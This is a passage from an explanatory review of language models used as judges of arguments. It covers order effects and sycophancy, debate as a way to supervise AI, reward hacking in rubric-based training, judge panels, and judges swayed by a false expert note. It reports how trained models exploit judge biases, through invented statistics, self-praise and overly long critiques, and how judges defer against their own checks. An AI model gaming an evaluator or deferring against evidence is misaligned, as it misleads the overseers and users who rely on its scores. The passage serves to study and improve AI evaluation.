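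Some reversals would happen even if the order stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it read no arguments. At that consistency, two runs would differ in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, depending on how the model's uncertainty is spread over the cases, so its 11% reversal rate may be ordinary variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should differ in at most 6% of cases. Its 18% reversal rate suggests that order had a real effect.

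Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to change its original decision when it could see it in the conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, because the argument then looks like disagreement from a user. When two advocates argue opposite sides, the model has no single user to agree with.

The substance of the submissions mattered somewhat. When a model argued against itself, the version that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Among the judges, the Qwen models favoured the submission with more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one with fewer.

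The two law graduates mentioned earlier compared submissions for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs (a kappa of 0.12). Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the models did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. GPT-4o relied most on arguments from purpose, so the graduates may have minded such arguments less than the models did. The evidence for this is weak because there were only four advocates and the graduates agreed so little.

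### Precedent and policy

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI*, which found that GPT-4o ignored sympathy for a defendant, also counted the kinds of reasons the model gave. A military commander convicted of aiding war crimes was appealing, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the commander's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times. Earlier experiments had given the same case to 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. The table shows how many of the written explanations mentioned each kind of reason.

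| Reason mentioned | GPT-4o | Federal judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
| Statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
| Policy | 0% | 16% | 63% |

"Policy" here means the ruling's effect on future behaviour, so it is an even rougher stand-in for principle than purpose is. GPT-4o's longer explanations (145 words on average, compared with 93 for the judges) account for most of the gap in precedent, since the rates per 100 words are almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.66. They don't explain why GPT-4o never mentioned policy.

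GPT-4o cited precedent in nearly every explanation, but when the precedent opposed the conviction instead of supporting it, the share of convictions GPT-4o upheld fell by only 22 percentage points. The students often discussed policy, but they followed precedent at least as closely as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider the moral and practical effects of a ruling. They used the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction. It now mentioned policy, but only to defend the existing rule. Yet it could describe reasoning that it did not use in its own decision, since it predicted that two of five fictional judges with different philosophies would overturn the conviction.

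Most newer models also followed precedent. The researchers tested o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and three Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, each at two temperatures. The models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', except for those of GPT-4.1, which at one temperature tended to decide against the precedent. These comparisons cover only decisions, so they don't show whether newer models mention policy more often in their reasons. In a second case, about which state's law applied to a car accident, models again mostly followed the law, while the law had no clear effect on the decisions of 61 professional judges.

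More recent models can recognise arguments from purpose and consequences. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, ten models and three law-trained annotators used 14 questions to classify 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Two of the questions asked whether an opinion followed a law's text or its purpose, and whether it applied strict rules or considered consequences. Both were among the five questions on which the annotators agreed most often (76% to 81% of comparisons), and the models agreed with the annotators about as often on those five (75% to 79%). Giving the models a summary of a justice's philosophy, without the justice's name, also raised their accuracy in predicting that justice's answer from 50% to 62%. If a recent model gives purpose little weight, it is probably not because the model fails to recognise it.

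### Instructions that rank the evidence

A user can unintentionally make a model judge favor facts over principles. Suppose a scoring guide gives 3 points for specific statistics, 2 for expert opinion and 1 for theoretical claims without support. The statistic about 40 towns with new cameras earns 3 points, while the objection about privacy earns 1, however well the resident argues it. Someone who sees only the scores could conclude that the model prefers statistics, when it is following the guide.

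In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used a similar ranking in 60 debates between ten models. They told the debaters that the judge would treat specific statistics, named examples and verifiable cases as the strongest evidence, followed by expert testimony, with general examples and unsupported theoretical claims last. The debaters also had to label each opening argument as evidence or principle, so the ranking gave them a reason to choose evidence before judging began.

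The six model judges received a different set of instructions, which also favoured specific evidence but warned against automatically preferring real-world examples to principled arguments. The judges had to consider how strong and universal a principle was, how directly the evidence supported the practical claims, and whether the practical arguments addressed the concerns behind the principle.

Prasad and Nguyen never varied either set of instructions, so we can't tell how much the ranking changed the speeches or how much the warning changed the verdicts. The verdicts were also unreliable. The judges were unanimous in only 38% of debates. The side opposing the motion won 72% of debates, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to choose balanced topics.

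### Duties and consequences

Moral philosophy separates arguments from principle and arguments from outcomes more sharply than law does. In an example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a person who reasons from duties holds that lying is wrong in itself, while a utilitarian, who judges actions by their outcomes, would accept a lie that prevents harm. No known test has a model judge compare these two kinds of argument for the same conclusion. The ChangeMyView study found no clear difference between disputes about values and disputes about facts, but it classified disputes by what people were arguing about, not by whether they argued from principle.

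De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, came close to such a test. They used a logic program to check that 156 dilemmas from classic novels each involved two duties nobody could fulfil together. A small Gemma 4 model then argued each dilemma from one of five ethical frameworks, including Kant's ethics of duty and utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers at a time, judged them against one another, and learned to write more like the winners. All eight answers came from the same framework, so the experiment can't show whether the judge prefers Kant or utilitarianism.

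The study does show what the judge rewarded within each framework. Of the style features the researchers measured, words of obligation such as "must" and "should" were most strongly linked with winning. During training, the model used these words more and "because" less. Most changes in style went in the same direction under all five frameworks, and the model even used fewer Kantian terms when it argued as a Kantian. The judge may have been rewarding a firm tone more than a well-developed principle, although firm answers could also have been clearer.

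On ordinary arguments, the judge reached the same verdict in both orders for two thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument people rated higher. Learning to win the judge's approval made the model's answers more consistent but did not improve its moral judgment. On difficult moral choices, swapping the options changed the trained model's answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often.

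Other research addresses related questions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) had models argue from duty or from utility, but to people rather than to model judges. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examined the reasons models give for their own choices when a driverless car can't avoid a crash. More capable models relied more on duties when the two groups in danger were the same size, but shifted towards consequences when one group was larger. Model judges tend to favour conclusions that match their own. If they also favour their own style of reasoning, the weight they give a principle could change with the number of people at risk.

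## How should a model judge of arguments be tested and used?

Nobody appears to have tested a model judge on arguments that differ only in whether they use statistics, examples, experts or principles as evidence. Anyone who plans to rely on a judge can run this test first, and will learn more about that judge than from studies of older models.

### Four versions of one argument

The researcher starts by writing each argument in four versions, each with a different type of support. These four are all 20 words long and support the claim that the council should put a speed camera on Mill Road:

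- **Statistic.** Across 40 towns, roads with new speed cameras had 30% fewer injuries in the following year than the year before.
- **Example.** Station Road, a similar street nearby, had serious accidents every winter until the council put up a speed camera there.
- **Expert.** Dr Evans, who has studied road safety for twenty years, says a speed camera would prevent injuries on Mill Road.
- **Principle.** A town should protect children from drivers who endanger them, even if that costs money or annoys people who speed.

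The claims have to be about what someone should do, because a principle can't support a purely factual claim like "cameras prevent injuries."

Next, people who know how to assess evidence rate how strongly each version supports the claim, and the researcher rewrites the versions until the ratings are about equal. On a 7-point scale, the researcher might require the whole confidence interval for the average difference to lie within a quarter of a point of zero. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a test with only a handful of raters can easily miss a real one.

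The judge then compares the versions two at a time. Four versions make six pairs, and showing each pair in both orders takes 12 verdicts per claim. A separate panel, drawn from the audience the judge is supposed to represent, picks one version from each of the same pairs. Soumik used a similar design to show that judges favor formatting more than people do.

Suppose the judge chooses the statistic over the example in 65% of pairs. If the panel does the same, the judge is predicting its audience well, although both give statistics more credit than the raters think they deserve. If the panel splits evenly, neither the panel nor the raters share the judge's preference.

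Sample verdicts in the prompt can distort the results. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged answers to questions about videos after seeing a few sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. Samples that were mostly rejections had almost no effect. A test of evidence types should therefore either leave out sample verdicts or use a set in which each type wins equally often.

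### How many arguments the test needs

A judge with no preference would choose the statistic over the example 50% of the time. To tell a true win rate of 60% from 50%, the researcher needs about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 pairs.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided threshold, at which a judge with no preference would appear to have one in 5% of tests. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it is real. With only 50 pairs, that chance would be about 29%. Detecting a smaller preference, such as a true win rate of 55%, would require about 780 pairs.

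The pairs must be independent, so the researcher needs 194 different claims. Swapping the order or running the judge again produces more verdicts but no new pairs. The judge will also reverse its verdict on some pairs when the order changes, which leaves them without a clear winner. If that happens in 20% of pairs, the researcher needs 194/0.8 ≈ 243 claims to get 194 clear verdicts.

Testing all six pairings makes at least one false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% threshold by six corrects for this but raises the number of clear verdicts needed per pairing from 194 to about 300. Comparing the judge with the panel also takes more data, because the panel's win rate is itself an estimate. If the judge and the panel assessed separate sets of pairs, telling 60% from 50% would take about 390 pairs for each. Using the same pairs for both usually reduces that number, since both will tend to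 favor an unusually good example.

### What the test would miss

Comparing arguments of equal strength can reveal a judge's preferences, but not whether it recognises weak evidence. To test that, the researcher needs deliberately flawed versions, such as one where the study covers 4 towns instead of 40, one where Station Road is really a motorway, or one where Dr Evans is a dentist. A good judge should choose these less often than the originals.

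An overall win rate of 50% can also hide strong preferences. A judge might favour statistics in arguments about health and examples in arguments about education, just as people's preferences vary with the topic, so the researcher should report results by topic. Half of the arguments should oppose the proposal, in case the judge favours one side whatever the evidence. Most everyday arguments combine several appeals, and a judge that weighs each type fairly on its own may still overrate a statistic attributed to a professor.

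The panel's choices measure perceived persuasiveness. Measuring persuasive effect would take a separate experiment in which each person reads only one version. The judge's own explanations can't supply the missing evidence, because they often leave out the feature that decided the verdict.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue for opposing answers. A less capable judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that the method works only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. If developers train the debaters by rewarding the winner, a judge that favours the false side will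 teach them to argue for falsehoods.

A judge's bias toward one kind of evidence can remove the true side's advantage in a debate. Suppose the true side normally wins 60% of debates, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The false side then invents a statistic, and the judge gives statistics so much weight that this doubles the false side's odds. The true side's odds fall to 0.75 to 1, and it wins only 43% of debates. The honest debater can reply that the statistic is invented, but this helps only if the judge checks.

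Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested whether judges do. One model wrote a solution to a problem in programming, logic or mathematics. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether the solution was right and why. A weaker model, the judge, then gave a verdict. The table shows macro-F1, where 1 is perfect, for judges that saw the solution alone, the solution with the first model's defence of it, or the solution with the critic's opening statement.

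| Task and judge | Solution only | With the author's defence | With the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
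| Programming, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped in five of the eight cases, but they compared it with the author's defence, which made all three judges worse in mathematics. Compared with reading the solution alone, the critic clearly helped in only four cases. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing.

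*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the paper behind these results, looked for two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge had to treat the criticism as a claim to check. GPT-OSS-20B met neither condition in programming. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it worked through the problem itself in 67% when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. In the rest of the verdicts where it saw the opening, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Qwen3.5-35B did its own check in at least 94% of reviewed cases, with or without a critic.

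Even judges that check may rely heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap must come from the difficulty of the problems, since critics make more mistakes on hard ones. The researchers also suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic. That works as long as the critic is honest, but supervision by debate is meant for cases where the critic might not be. One commenter objected that the set-up was a grading aid rather than a real debate, because nobody had to defend an answer they thought was false.

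A judge can also check the answers to these tasks by working through the problem. Prior beliefs matter more on public controversies, which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

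| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over the single adviser was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance. A single adviser who is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. Real advisers are usually right, which creates a different danger. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

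GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people. Giving it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges raised its accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters knew those details and 77.3% when they didn't. But the details did not make its verdicts match that person's more often (66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without them). A model can be more accurate than the people it imitates and still predict their decisions poorly.

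The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and hardly ever told stories, so the study can't show whether a false but moving anecdote would have been more persuasive than a true statistic. Debate also doesn't help every model judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%.

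### How a judge's taste becomes a model's style

Repeatedly training a language model to write more like the answers a judge prefers can turn a small preference into a large one.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a statistic, and the judge picks the answer with the statistic 60% of the time when only one of two equally good answers has one. After each round, the model writes statistics as often as they appeared in the winning answers. If a share *p* of answers had a statistic before the round, the share afterwards is

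p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both answers have a statistic, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. The share of answers with a statistic rises from 20% to 23% after one round, 64% after ten and 94% after twenty. The answers are no better, and if real statistics are hard to find, the model has an incentive to invent them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. In each run, they added a 0.5 bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had one chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and its total score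 kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

Rewarding self-praise did the most damage on health questions. Ordinary training raised the model's result on a separate health test from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large given that the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so a natural bias would probably act more slowly.

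The model discovered a feature sooner when that feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. This is worrying because evidence such as statistics and citations often accompanies good answers. A model could learn to add evidence because it improves the answers, then keep adding it after it stops helping.

Debate can slow reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge's scores rose. When the same model also learned to criticise the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

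The debate worked only after the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A debate that protects against one bias can therefore still train the debaters to exploit another.

Developers can also correct the judge before training begins. The method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) starts with pairs of answers in which neither has the unwanted feature, such as jargon or vagueness. A model adds the feature to the answer people rejected, and the judge then trains on the new pairs. Doing this for statistics would need more care. If every added statistic appeared in a losing answer, the judge could learn to distrust statistics in general, so some pairs should have a relevant, accurate statistic in the winning answer.

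### What essay grades and persuasion scores can support

Teachers can defend a model's grades most easily when they have checked the model against their own marking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which models gave essays lower scores than people did and penalised minor errors that people overlooked. If a model marks a sample of essays 0.8 points lower than the teacher on average, adding 0.8 to every grade corrects the average but leaves the penalty for minor errors in place, and that penalty may fall mostly on students writing in a second language.

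Suppose the corrected grades still differ from the teacher's by a standard deviation of 1 point out of 10. If the pass mark is 5 and the model gives an essay 5.5, there is roughly a 31% chance that the teacher would have failed it. But the average grade of 100 such essays would have a random error of 1/√100 = 0.1 points. The model's grades could therefore support a claim that a class has improved, but a human needs to read the essay when deciding whether to pass a student near the boundary.

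That comparison between classes is unreliable if one class has learned what raises the judge's scores. If its teacher tells students to put a statistic in every paragraph, their average score may rise without any improvement in their reasoning, and grading more essays won't reveal the problem.

A score for persuasive power needs the same kind of check against the right audience. If a judge's ratings have matched that audience's on similar texts, its scores can support the claim that readers will probably find one text more convincing than another. They can't show how many points a text will move opinion, because models predict changes of mind poorly. A campaign could reasonably use a judge to cut 200 drafts to 20, then measure the effect of those 20 on people, with a control group.

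It is harder for developers to use a model judge to test whether a new model is dangerously persuasive. If the new model writes in a style the judge scores highly, its score will rise even if it persuades people no better than the old one. If it persuades people in ways the judge doesn't detect, its score could stay the same even though it is more dangerous. A reassuring score from a model judge is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment with people.

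### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy for one judge's biases is to let several models vote, but this works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation of φ:

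effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main set of questions, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

On the main set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, its best member 71.8%, and its average member 67.5%. On two other sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, but a user without human answers can't tell which judge is best. A panel therefore gives some protection against choosing a bad judge, but it won't remove a preference that most models share, such as one for expert labels.

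Letting judges discuss a case can make them less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels in which some judges had instructions to hold a false general belief about the topic. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed (11.1% and 27.8%). Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. A user who wants a panel should choose different models and have them vote separately.

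### Explicit rubrics

A rubric, or list of criteria for the judge to apply, helps most when the criteria are concrete. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. The models agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with one another on how well an answer did its task. The figures were 58% and 66% for two more subjective criteria.

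Rewriting the vague parts of a rubric may make model judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, score news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On the summaries, the judges' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.07, from 0.58, while their agreement with human experts did not change detectably. Neither measure clearly improved on the medical conversations or chat replies. Han and Kim also cite research on essay scoring in which sample essays, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while more complicated rubrics made the scoring worse.

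A judge using a rubric can also give credit for the appearance of an argument. For example, a criterion might be "supports the claim with a statistic and explains why it is relevant". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI found that judges often gave full credit to answers that met only one part of a criterion like this. The judges also gave credit when an answer only implied the required point or was just on the same topic.

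These errors grew more common as a model trained on the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the model's medical answers by rubric. A panel of three stronger models then checked each criterion the model had newly earned credit for. All three rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the answers from before training. The new answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric that rewards the presence of evidence therefore also needs to penalize false or irrelevant evidence.

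### Judges that can check the facts

Many of the failures described so far involve claims the judge could not check, such as invented citations. Instructions alone do not reliably fix this. Telling judges to ignore their own beliefs or to verify statistics often failed or made them suspicious of good evidence too, although organising the evidence by source and adding a rule for weighing it helped some models. A judge with a search engine could find out whether a cited study exists and what it found.

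But access to the facts doesn't guarantee the judge will follow them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (November 2026) studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database. The judges could query the database, run code and open files. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then ran the judge again with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

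The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. It affected all four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, on all five sets of tasks. In the database example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still failed the work because the expert had failed it. The two Claude models did the same in 67% to 75% of their overturned verdicts, investigating and stating the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The two open-weight models more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

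The Claude models gave in more often on cases they had investigated for longer. This may only mean that hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt, but it suggests that telling these judges to look harder won't be enough. Among notes that gave an opinion, those attributed to a domain expert had the most effect and those attributed to another model judge had the least. A note that named a source without giving an opinion had almost no effect. Even a note from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

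The best of four remedies was a single line that told the judge not to defer to earlier reviews. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 80% of the time by itself, these figures imply an accuracy of

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 72%

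with the note, and

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 78%

with the note and the warning. The warning recovers most of the loss, but the judge would still do slightly better if it never saw the note. That calculation depends on the note always contradicting the judge, as it did in the experiment. Real reviewers are often right, so a user may not want to discard their opinions. One way to keep them is to have the judge reach its verdict without the note, then ask a person to look at the cases where the judge and the reviewer disagree.
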